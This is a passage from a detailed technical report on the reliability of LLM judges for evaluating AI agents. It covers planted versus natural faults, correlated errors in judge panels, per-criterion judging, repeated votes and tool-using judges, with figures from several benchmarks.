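With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, holistic judging was better at catching shallow reflection, where the agent sums up its progress without noticing what is missing, and reports that drift off topic. In one pair, the original agent noted that its first search had been too broad and planned more specific queries, while the edited agent merely restated its goal. Restating the goal can look reasonable as a single step, but the problem is clearer when a judge sees that the agent learned nothing from the failed search. Each fault was tested on only 30 to 40 pairs, so it is uncertain exactly which faults each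 method catches better.

Fine-grained judging did better at detecting repeated searches, omitted evidence, poor writing and incomplete coverage. In REFLECT's example of incomplete coverage, the edit shortened one explanation, so the judge could see the fault in that passage without considering the whole report.

Judges find it harder to detect missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues removed facts from medical notes or inserted errors into them, and gave judges the transcript of the consultation for comparison. With ties counted as half, so that 50% was chance level, eight judge designs scored 79% to 94% on added or altered content but only 50% to 63% on omissions. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not solve the problem. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better, but even the more sensitive version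 of this method caught only 36.9% of notes with omissions, with a 6.2% false-alarm rate.

These results suggest that different judges should check different parts of a search agent's work. Fine-grained judges could check the queries, how the agent read each page and the support for each citation. A holistic judge could assess whether the search changed direction when it should have and whether the report stayed on topic. A completeness judge could first list what the question and the retrieved pages require, then check the report against that list. Wang and colleagues compared fine-grained and holistic judging but did not combine them, so the benefit of a mixed ensemble is unknown.

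### Faults that agents make naturally

An agent's own mistakes may look quite different from planted ones. To compare them, Mohammadi had Qwen 2.5 14B handle 60 refund requests. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of the runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The checker could not detect unnecessary lookups or invented promises, so the runs may have contained other faults.

In the later rerun of the planted-fault test, the step-checking judge flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops, down from 48 in the first run. With the same set-up, it flagged only 6 of the 13 early stops that occurred naturally. In the planted stops, the agent told the customer that it was still looking into the request, whereas in the seven natural stops that the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the matter.

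The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the 47 that the checker had passed. The step-checking judge flagged 4 of those 47. The reply-only judge's flag rate was 46 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on passed runs, compared with 38 points for the step-checking judge. This reverses their order on planted faults. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to establish a new ranking, and the same model was both agent and judge. But the result is a good reason not to choose a judge based on planted faults alone.

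Planted faults can also be recognisable as edits. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark in which judges must find the step where someone planted an error. A simple program that looked at the words of one step at a time found the planted error in all 311 runs by an agent playing a text game. GPT-4.1, which could compare all the steps, found it in 58.8% of those runs.

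In almost all of these runs, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error, a side effect of how the benchmark's designers inserted it. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these runs reached at least 99.7% accuracy. When the researchers added reasoning to the later steps, the accuracy of those judges fell by 31 to 99 points, while the accuracy of untrained judges fell by at most nine. High scores on planted faults are therefore especially doubtful for a judge trained on faults planted the same way.

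On another benchmark, the word-based program and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall. The program scored higher on the 108 planted failures (65.7% against 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 scored higher on the 55 natural ones (54.5% against 20.0%). The tie therefore depended on the mix of planted and natural failures. The two groups also contained different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the reversal.

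Real errors also tend to affect later steps, as the outdated price did in the Larkford run. In REFLECT, an edit to one step leaves the later steps unchanged. A judge might notice a planted fault because the next steps do not follow from it, or miss one because it caused no further damage.

The mixture of faults matters as well. Mohammadi's step-checking judge had 86% recall when the six types were equally common. If invented promises made up half the faults and the other five types shared the rest equally, the same judge's recall would be:

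0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 99.2% = 58.6%

Faults are also much rarer in most real work than in these tests. At the detection rates Ghafouri measured for the strongest judge, 63% of its warnings would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were.

Planted faults are still useful for testing whether a judge can detect a particular kind of error when given particular evidence. To set a threshold for real use, a developer also needs runs that nobody has edited. When Fox and colleagues moved from their benchmark to notes from commercial products, none of the thresholds they had set on planted errors carried over.

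## Measured effects of using more than one judge

Most planted-fault tests measure one judge at a time, so they don't show what extra judges add. The benefit of a panel depends on the baseline, because a panel can do better than its average member but worse than its best one, which would also be cheaper to use alone. Researchers have measured panels of different models, separate calls for separate criteria, and repeated calls to the same judge.

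### Nine models with the same blind spots

The nine judges in Kohli's panel mostly did natural language inference. In the usual version of this task, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. He also tried the panel on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers to a request. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 items from each of four datasets.

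| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which the judges keep their measured error patterns but make mistakes independently. The real panel falls well short of the simulated one because its members fail on the same items. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, their answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

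Comparing the panel with the best judge slightly understates the panel's usefulness, since finding the best judge requires labelled examples. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points on average. A panel therefore gives a developer who has no labels some protection against picking a weak judge. A developer who can label a few hundred cases would probably get better results by finding the best judge and using it alone.

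Judges from different companies had only slightly less correlated errors than judges from the same company. The average correlation was 0.39 for pairs from different companies and about 0.44 for pairs from the same company. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. For six of the judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI, by up to 1.3 points.

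Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature had almost no effect on the correlation between the judges. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. More elaborate ways of counting votes hardly helped. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires labeled data, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 0.2 points.

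Some of the shared errors may be on ambiguous questions where the judges sensibly chose the less popular answer. To test this, Kohli looked separately at the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. He estimated that ten people labelling the same datasets would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

None of these tasks involves a long record or an agent, and the judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. The correlation might differ for newer models reading a search agent's trajectory.

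### Six judges of tool calls

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a task closer to agents' work, assessing plans for using tools. Each of the 3,808 records contains a request, descriptions of 8 to 19 available tools, and a correct sequence of two to five tool calls. Five models each wrote a sequence for every request. The calls were not run, so the judges assessed the plans without seeing any tool results.

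An ordinary program scored each plan from 0 to 1 on four metrics: the choice of tools, the names of the arguments supplied to them, the order of the calls, and how many of the required tools the plan included. Six language-model judges scored the same four metrics, using only 0, 0.5 and 1. If the program's score is p and the judge's is s, the judge's alignment on that metric is:

1 − |p − s|

Verma and colleagues also rewrote every request in easy, medium and hard versions, with the hard ones worded more vaguely. On the hard requests, when the judges did not see the correct sequence, the researchers report alignment of 77% to 82% for most of the models that wrote plans. A jury of all six judges reached 79.5%, and the best single judge, GPT-5.4, reached 79.8%.

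Individual results varied more widely than described, from 69.0% to 84.6%, and depended heavily on which model had written the plans. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment of 1 − |p − 1| = p, where p is the plan's own score. The table compares such a judge with the real judges on the hard requests.

| Model that wrote the plans | Full marks for every plan | Average of six judges | Best of six judges |
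|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 77.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 70.6% | 73.3% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the judges did no better than approving everything. Averaged over the five models, they did only about three points better. Differences of about one point mean little, because Verma and colleagues found that averaging over task types in a different way could shift their figures by up to 1.5 points.

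The judges' shared instructions may have contributed to this. When there was no correct sequence to compare against, the instructions made full marks the default, and pairs of judges gave identical scores 92.6% of the time. Verma and colleagues then changed the default to 0.5, which raised average alignment by at most one point for three of the plan writers, but by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3 3B. Shared instructions can make every judge on a panel lenient in the same way.

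Verma and colleagues take the jury's failure to beat its best member as confirmation that the judges make errors on the same cases. But they did not calculate the correlation between the judges' errors, and combining scores changes little when the scores are nearly identical.

Showing the judges the correct sequence reduced the share of identical scores to 79.1%. It helped some judges and hurt others, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment by an average of 3.9 points. In a further test on plans by Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers gave Gemini the correct sequence for an unrelated request. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the right sequence or the unrelated one, and 84.6% with neither. QwQ-32B's alignment was almost the same with the unrelated sequence as with none, so the model seems to have ignored that sequence.

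### When the answer key is wrong

The program that scored the plans applied a strict test of order. In one record, a user asks whether a purchase is unusual in its amount and timing. The expected sequence checks the timing, then the amount, and then combines the results. Llama 3.3 70B's plan checked the amount first. The order of these two checks makes no difference, but the program gave the plan only 0.33 for order. QwQ-32B, as a judge, gave it full marks and was counted as badly misaligned because its score was so far from the program's.

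A human annotator reviewed 480 of the program's scores on hard requests and agreed with 92.7% of them. When Verma and colleagues applied the annotator's corrections to the program's scores, QwQ-32B's alignment on those cases fell from 82.9% to 74.3%, and it dropped from first to fourth among the six judges. GPT-OSS-120B took first place.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make judges look more correlated than they are. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and two judges each make mistakes 10% of the time, independently of each other. When a label is wrong, both judges will usually disagree with it, and both will appear to be mistaken. Each judge would appear to err on 14% of items, and the two would appear to err together on:

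0.05 × 0.9² + 0.95 × 0.1² = 5.0%

The judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.25, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Any measured correlation between judges may come partly from this effect, especially when real errors are rare.

### One criterion at a time

Patel and colleagues' code experiments suggested that a single judge performs worse when it has too many criteria to consider. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on much longer material in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 yes-or-no checks. In each, the judge reads an agent's work and decides whether it meets one stated requirement. Of these checks, 1,615 are on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 are on the trajectories of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens.

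Two groups of people labelled every check independently and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers then re-examined the evidence wherever the groups disagreed. They measured judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that a judge marks as met and the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet. A judge that marks every requirement as met scores 50%. The researchers calculated balanced accuracy separately for four categories of requirement and averaged the results.

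When judges checked one requirement per call, the best ones scored close to the human annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on research reports, where the two groups of annotators averaged 94.5%. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the annotators scored 90.5%.

Peng and colleagues then gave six other judges several requirements in the same call. The table shows the percentage-point change in balanced accuracy on coding trajectories for four of those judges.

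| Requirements per call | Seed 2.0 Pro | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −1.9 | −4.9 | −8.9 | −20.0 |
| Three | −11.5 | −19.3 | −27.8 | −25.6 |
| Four | −15.7 | −23.0 | −26.0 | −31.3 |
| Five | −25.8 | −35.4 | −31.6 | −19.7 |

All six judges did worse with four or five requirements per call. Some of these losses would bring a judge close to guessing. The effect was much smaller on research reports, where the changes with four requirements per call ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.8.

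The individual figures are rough because this experiment used only a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 checks on coding trajectories. If the sample had the same mix as the full benchmark, agents failed to meet the requirement in only about 29 of these checks, so a few changed verdicts could move the score by several points. One judge even scored 6.6 points higher with three requirements per call than with one. But the drops in score at four and five requirements per call are too large and consistent to be due to chance.

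This is probably because the evidence in a trajectory is scattered over many tool calls, and the judge has to find different pieces of it for each requirement. Each program in the AIME experiment was short and had all the evidence in one place, which may be why one judge checking correctness, logic and syntax together did as well as three judges. However, the two sets of RuVerBench checks differ in more than length, because the judges of research reports saw only the question and the finished report, not the agent's searches or the text of its sources.

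For a search agent, these results favour separate calls when judges read the full trajectory. If a judge reads only the final report, grouping several criteria in one call would save money and probably reduce accuracy only slightly. The requirements in RuVerBench, such as whether the agent read a file before editing it, are also narrower than most judges' roles. A role such as source quality covers many questions of that kind, so a judge given only that role would still have to check several things at once.

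### Asking the same judge again

Peng and colleagues also sampled each of the same six judges up to nine times on the same check and took the majority answer. On coding trajectories, three votes raised balanced accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Increasing to five votes added at most one more point for most judges, and further votes made little difference. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points from any number of votes.

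One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points on coding trajectories with three votes but got worse with nine, losing 3.6 points. A majority vote makes a judge's most common answer more likely to win, whether that answer is right or wrong. On 80.2% of the checks, GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct answer in most of its nine runs, and voting removed its occasional mistakes. On the other 19.8%, it was usually wrong, and voting made it worse. A single call was right on these checks 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5%, and a vote of five 4.4%. A vote of nine was never right, but this was guaranteed because the researchers used the same nine runs to sort the checks into the two groups.

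Sampling Mohammadi's step-checking judge three times brought no measurable improvement. The judge was very consistent and repeated the same mistakes, so there was little random error to remove. A developer can check in advance whether repeated votes might help by running the judge twice on the same records. If its verdicts rarely change, more votes will cost money without improving them.

### Do the best judges make different mistakes?

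One result from RuVerBench seems to favour panels. Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. They conclude that judges with similar scores are not interchangeable. If so, these three should correct one another's errors far better than Kohli's nine judges did.

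Overlap is not the same as correlation, and Peng and colleagues do not define how they calculated it. The most natural reading is that, for each pair of judges, they divided the number of checks both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong, and then averaged over the three pairs. If both judges have error rate e and their overlap is J, they are both wrong on a share 2eJ / (1 + J) of the checks. The correlation between their errors is then:

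φ = [2J / (1 + J) − e] / (1 − e)

The three judges' average error rate, calculated as 100% minus their average balanced accuracy, is 7.4% on research reports and 13.0% on coding trajectories. The formula then gives correlations of 0.22 for the reports and 0.24 for the trajectories. These are estimates, and other definitions of overlap would change them considerably, as the table shows.

| Possible definition of overlap | Estimated correlation, research reports | Estimated correlation, coding trajectories |
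|---|---|---|
| Errors both judges made, divided by errors either made | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Errors both judges made, divided by one judge's errors | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Errors all three made, divided by errors any of them made | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The last row uses Yang and colleagues' beta model to estimate the result for two judges from the result for three. The error rates are also somewhat uncertain, because balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two kinds of check even when one is much more common. If the true error rates were half as high, the estimates in the first row would rise to 0.25 and 0.30.

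On the most natural reading, the correlation is clearly above zero but lower than the 0.39 that Kohli measured. The overlap percentages exaggerate the difference, because judges that rarely make mistakes will rarely make them on the same item by chance. Two independent judges, each with an error rate of 7.4%, would have an overlap of 3.8%, so the observed 16.1% is about four times what chance would produce. Kohli's judges were wrong much more often. His average correlation corresponds to an overlap of about 42%, compared with 19% for independent judges with the same error rate.

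Rare errors don't guarantee a low correlation. Kohli's judges made few errors on RewardBench, but their correlation there was 0.44. The judges in RuVerBench were newer, and they also differed in strictness. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional steps as required, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. In a yes-or-no check, a strict judge typically errs by rejecting work that meets the requirement, and a lenient judge by accepting work that doesn't, so their mistakes fall on different checks and the correlation is lower.

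A panel could be worth having if the correlation is near 0.2 but not if it is near 0.4. Peng and colleagues did not test a panel of the three models, but the beta model can roughly estimate how accurate a majority vote would be if all three had the average error rate.

| Error rate | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three judges | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Best of the three | 5.3% | 10.6% |
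| Majority, at the estimated correlation (0.22 or 0.24) | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Majority, at Kohli's correlation (0.39) | 5.8% | 10.8% |

The panel would beat its best member by about a point at the lower correlation, but would do slightly worse at Kohli's. Both majority figures are estimates. A real panel with one strict judge and two lenient ones could behave differently, because the lenient judges would outvote the strict one whenever they both missed a fault it caught.

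### Panels on phone tasks and short texts

Other researchers have tested actual votes with newer models or on agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of judging, using a collection of 931 runs by agents operating Android phones. People labelled each run as a success or a failure. Some methods showed the judge many screenshots from the run, one relied mainly on text descriptions of the screen, and another split the task into subgoals and checked each one.

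One ensemble combined six judging methods, all using GPT-5-mini as the judge, and accepted a run if at least three methods approved it. It flagged about 88% of the failed runs and 7% of the successful ones as failures, and its overall accuracy was 91.0%. The best single method, which shows the judge 48 screenshots and a short set of guidelines, reached 90.8%.

The vote did let the researchers make judging stricter. When they required five approvals out of six, so that any two objections were enough to reject a run, the vote flagged about 96% of the failed runs but also 33% of the successful ones. A developer might accept that many false alarms if a failed run would do serious damage, but in a feedback loop the false alarms would send the agent back to repair a lot of work that was already correct.

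Wang and colleagues also looked for runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. They found 48 with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Most of GPT-5-mini's errors were rejections of successful runs, while 71 of Qwen's 78 were approvals of failed ones. Even so, 22 runs were on both lists, compared with about four expected by chance. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.32, but it covers only errors that persisted across most of the methods and may not apply to ordinary ones.

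*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more recent models on short texts, using nine sets of human judgments that covered material such as chemistry answers, medical advice, learners' essays and chatbot conversations. Three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated each text on one criterion at a time. The combined rating was the median of the three.

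The median did not beat the most accurate single judge on any of the nine sets. It matched that judge on one set and was up to 12.8 points behind on the other eight. The researchers picked the most accurate judge using the same data, which favours that judge. This could explain only the smaller deficits, and three of the eight deficits were statistically significant.

The largest deficit was on the learners' essays. Gemini gave the same level as the human raters 29.8% of the time, compared with 14.1% for Luna and 15.0% for DeepSeek. All three judges were harsher than the human raters, but Gemini was the least harsh, and the other two usually determined the median. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. In that case, a fourth judge with the same criteria would probably have made the same error.

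The researchers also compared the three language models with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They checked how the language models had answered in 84 of the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong. Although Jev works very differently from an ordinary language model, at least one of the three had given the same wrong answer in 96.0% of these cases. The figure would have been 50.3% if the errors had been independent, given each judge's general habits. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same kind as Jev, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

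Many of these items had also divided the human raters, so some of the repeated errors may be reasonable readings of unclear cases. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, though. On 12 items from a set of medical conversations, the language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, even though the physicians who labelled the items had been unanimous on 11 of them.

A second judge can still save money. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a cascade, in which Jev judges every case and passes the ones it is unsure of to a language model. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade tuned to match the best language model cost less than half as much, though it was usually slightly less accurate on new cases. In the main experiment, cascades beginning with Jev beat the best single judge by at most two points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. A cascade, like a panel, improves accuracy only if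 its judges make different mistakes.

### Why 90% accuracy is compatible with missed faults

The scores near 90% in RuVerBench are much higher than those in REFLECT, where no judge's accuracy on planted faults exceeded 54.5% in any of the three main categories, but the judges had different tasks. In RuVerBench, the judge is given a requirement and only has to decide whether the work meets it. In REFLECT, the judge gives a run or report an overall score or rates it on general qualities, and has to notice a small change without knowing what to look for.

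For example, a judge might easily answer whether the Larkford report gives a price that is valid this year. The same judge, asked to rate the report's accuracy from 1 to 5, might never think about the date. Suppose a developer's list of requirements covers half the faults that an agent commits, and the judge catches 90% of the faults that the list covers. Its recall on all faults would be:

0.5 × 90% = 45%

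Guessing gives 50% in RuVerBench but can give much less in REFLECT, where ties count as failures. REFLECT's faults can be tiny, whereas a typical unmet requirement in RuVerBench is a missing comparison, figure or step. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of their initial requirements as too ambiguous or impossible to verify, including one that demanded the most up-to-date information without giving a date to measure it against. A judge of a real search agent would have to deal with such requirements.

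Judges in RuVerBench did not see the sources for the research reports, so a judge that scored well there can tell whether a report contains what it should, but may not be able to tell whether its claims are true or supported by its citations.

Named requirements are a promising way to define judges' roles, but they can cause false alarms. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the requirements that a report meets, and its errors are independent, a report that meets all of its 20 requirements has a 64% chance of at least one false objection. Writing the requirements also takes work. People wrote them for each task in RuVerBench, which would be impractical for a search agent that receives a new question every few minutes.

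### Correct verdicts with mistaken critiques

All of these studies evaluate the judges' verdicts, which are labels, yes-or-no answers, or numbers. None tests whether an agent's next attempt improves when it receives the judges' comments. A panel that is no more accurate than its best member might still produce more useful critiques, since combining the critiques preserves objections that a vote would discard.

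Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest how often a vote can discard a correct rating. On their chatbot replies, the most accurate judge matched the human rating 54.4% of the time, but at least one of four judges matched it 68.5% of the time. Part of the gap is luck, since four different guesses on a five-level scale will often include the right one.

A judge can also reach a reasonable verdict for the wrong reason. In one of Verma and colleagues' records, a user asks how fast bacteria are growing in some cheese, what temperature is safe for storing it, and how long it would keep at that temperature. The plan contains calls for the first two questions but not the third. The scoring program gave it 0.67 for the order of its calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging without the correct sequence, gave it 0.5, which is close enough to earn a good alignment score. But Gemini's explanation was that the plan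 contained a redundant call, which would lead an agent to delete a step instead of adding the missing one.

Peng and colleagues read judges' explanations and found mistakes that would affect a feedback loop in different ways. Some judges accepted partial evidence as enough, which does little harm in a critique ensemble as long as another judge notices what is missing. Others added demands that were not in the requirement, such as particular wording. These do more harm, because the agent receives them as things to fix.

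## Judges that can use tools themselves

The agent never opened the council's list of charges, so a judge would have to open it to learn that a street-stall permit in Larkford now costs £55. You et al. give two reasons why a judge may need more than the material a developer supplies. The evidence may be in the state of a system, such as a file or database record that the trajectory doesn't show. Or the judge may need to look up a fact it doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

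### Checking a claim step by step

A judge with a browser could check the Larkford answer like this.

1. Split the answer into claims. "A street-stall permit in Larkford costs £40 a day" states a price and, because the user asked about this year, implies a date.
2. Fetch evidence. The judge opens the guide that the answer cites. If its role covers truth as well as citation support, it also searches for a newer source and finds the list of charges.
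3. Compare. The guide gives £40 but limits that price to permits issued before March 2024. The list gives £55.
4. Give a verdict. The guide supports the price but not the date, and the answer is wrong. A useful critique would include the right price and a link to the list.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations of sources that don't exist from citations of real sources that don't contain the claim. Ordinary software can help find the first kind by testing whether a URL works, but finding the second kind requires reading the page.

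*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a source that is relevant to a claim but doesn't support it. A report states that a Taylor series is a finite sum and cites an online calculus textbook, which covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

Comparing a claim with the evidence can be hard. In *LLMpedia* (2026), people and the judge disagreed most about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or merely failed to mention it. The difference matters to an agent acting on the critique, because it should correct a contradicted claim but may only need a better source for an unmentioned one.

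### From inspecting code to browsing the web

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced that name for judges that work as agents. They had three coding agents attempt 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Their judge could map a project's files, locate the ones relevant to a requirement, and read them. Three experts assessed the same work, then debated until they agreed.

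The experts found that OpenHands, one of the agents, had met 42.9% of the requirements. A plain judge estimated 11.5%, and the judge with file access estimated 42.6%. On individual requirements, file access raised agreement with the experts from 60.4% to 90.4%. The plain judge's mistakes therefore mostly came from rejecting work it couldn't see properly.

Zhuge and colleagues also added the judge's abilities one at a time. Agreement was 65.0% when the judge could only answer questions about the requirement, 76.0% with the map of files, 82.2% when it could also read them, and 90.4% when it could locate the right ones. A memory of its earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake led to others.

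The full evaluation cost $30.58 and took 118 minutes with the judge that had file access, compared with $29.63 and 11 minutes with the plain judge, which could not choose what it read. The experts spent 86.5 hours, which would cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) applied the idea to search agents. Each of its 130 tasks has its own judging program, in which one component extracts claims and links from the answer and another checks the claims against the cited pages. The results feed into a tree of yes-or-no criteria, some of which are critical. If any critical criterion under a heading fails, the heading scores 0, whereas in a vote the successful checks could outweigh the failure. Otherwise the heading scores the average of its non-critical criteria, or 1 if it has none. If a task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, an answer that exceeds the budget scores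 0, and one that stays within it but gets only three items right scores 0.6.

Human evaluators found the judging programs 99% correct. But the tasks and programs took at least 1,000 hours of human work, or nearly eight hours per task. A developer can't spend that long on every new question from a user.

By November 2026, You and colleagues could sort a large literature by four mechanisms: collaboration between judges, tools, memory, and planning what to check. They extend the basic formula for a judge, ŷ = J(x, C), into a process:

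oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is what the judge has established by step t, aₜ is its next check, and oₜ is the result of that check. The function u adds oₜ to the state sₜ, and g turns the final state into a verdict. In Larkford, aₜ might be opening the list of charges, and oₜ would be the text of the list.

The definition also covers judges that have no tools but reconsider their verdicts after reading each other's reasons. A result for "Agent-as-a-Judge" may therefore come from better evidence, more judges, or both.

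You and colleagues compared five such systems with three ordinary reasoning judges at choosing the better of two answers. On the RM-Bench benchmark, TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 83.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best ordinary judge. The other four systems scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three ordinary judges. On JudgeBench, the best ordinary judge scored one point higher than TIR-Judge. The systems use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their methods. The two answers also often contain everything needed to choose between them, so a search would often add little.

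### The same judge with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because the same model judged the same work with and without tools. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories. The agent searches the web in 61 of the tasks, changes files or databases in 42, and edits office documents on a computer in 52. With tools, the judge can browse the web or inspect a copy of the files, database or computer as the agent left them.

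Shi and colleagues scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted work that is correct with the share of correct work that the judge accepts. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average score across the seven kinds of task from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The largest gain was on presentations, where GPT-5-mini's score rose from 45.1 to 76.3. But a stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without them and outscored GPT-5-mini with tools.

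F1 is a poor measure of the judges on the search tasks. About two thirds of the items in the "deep" searches, which need several linked steps, were correct. A judge that accepted everything would therefore have an F1 of about 80, higher than GPT-5-mini's 75.7 with tools. Shi and colleagues' error rates are more informative. The table gives them as recall and false-alarm rates and shows how each changes when the judge has tools.

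| Judge and type of search | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, deep | 79% → 64% | 49% → 17% |
| GPT-5-mini, deep | 61% → 63% | 38% → 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, wide | 56% → 59% | 30% → 17% |
| GPT-5-mini, wide | 60% → 82% | 37% → 41% |

The gap between recall and the false-alarm rate widened by 12 to 18 percentage points in all four rows, so the tools helped the judges tell good work from bad. How they helped differed between rows. On deep searches, DeepSeek rejected fewer correct items but also missed more faults. In a feedback loop, it would send the agent fewer false objections but leave more errors uncorrected. The results for "wide" searches, which collect many items, are less certain because they cover only nine tasks and the labels came from a vote of six models.

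In one deep search, an agent had to name films that opened on the same day in China and the United States. The judge opened three pages that the answer cited for *The Beekeeper*, found a release date of 12 January 2024 for both countries, and accepted the film. The judge consulted only the agent's own sources, so it would have missed a mistake that those pages shared.

When DeepSeek misjudged a deep search, it had reasoned badly from the right evidence in about 54% of cases, misread what a tool returned in about 40%, and skipped a necessary tool or picked the wrong one in only about 6%. For long web pages, the judges read summaries written by the same model instead of the full text, so they could miss details such as an expiry date. Shi and colleagues left out searches whose answers change quickly, such as shopping and travel, so their benchmark barely tests judges on outdated prices.

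### Citation judges compared with people

Leung and colleagues tested how well judges check citations when software fetches each cited page for them. They generated overviews of 25 topics, altered about 60% of the claims, and extracted 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. Six models proposed a label for each pair, and a person reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. Two of the eight judges tested had helped propose the labels.

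On average, the judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all the claims that had been turned into their opposites. Their main weakness was rejecting claims that the cited page did support, which they did between 18% and 47% of the time, depending on the model. These rates come from only about 115 pairs, but they are high enough that an ensemble with such a judge would keep telling an agent to replace good sources.

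Many of the judges' disagreements came from overlapping roles. One set of instructions was for judging whether a page was relevant to the claim, and another was for judging whether it supported the claim. But the first set also mentioned support, so the judges disagreed about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim. A developer who assigns source quality and citation support to different judges could run into the same problem.

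More expensive judges were not reliably better. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B, but the differences between all eight models on factual support were within the margin of error.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares judges with people on claims from a working search system. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 95.0% of 101 claims and with another on 90.2% of 102 different claims. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 94.1% and 82.4%. A judge's apparent accuracy thus depended a good deal on the annotator and the claims used for comparison. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) also found that GPT-4o-mini agreed closely with people when classifying citation failures, scoring 0.79 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

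The judge in *GANDR* (2026) checked individual claims in legal answers. On 131 claims where two law-trained annotators agreed, it flagged 87.5% of the claims that had a problem, and 80.2% of its flags were correct.

### When agreement is misleading

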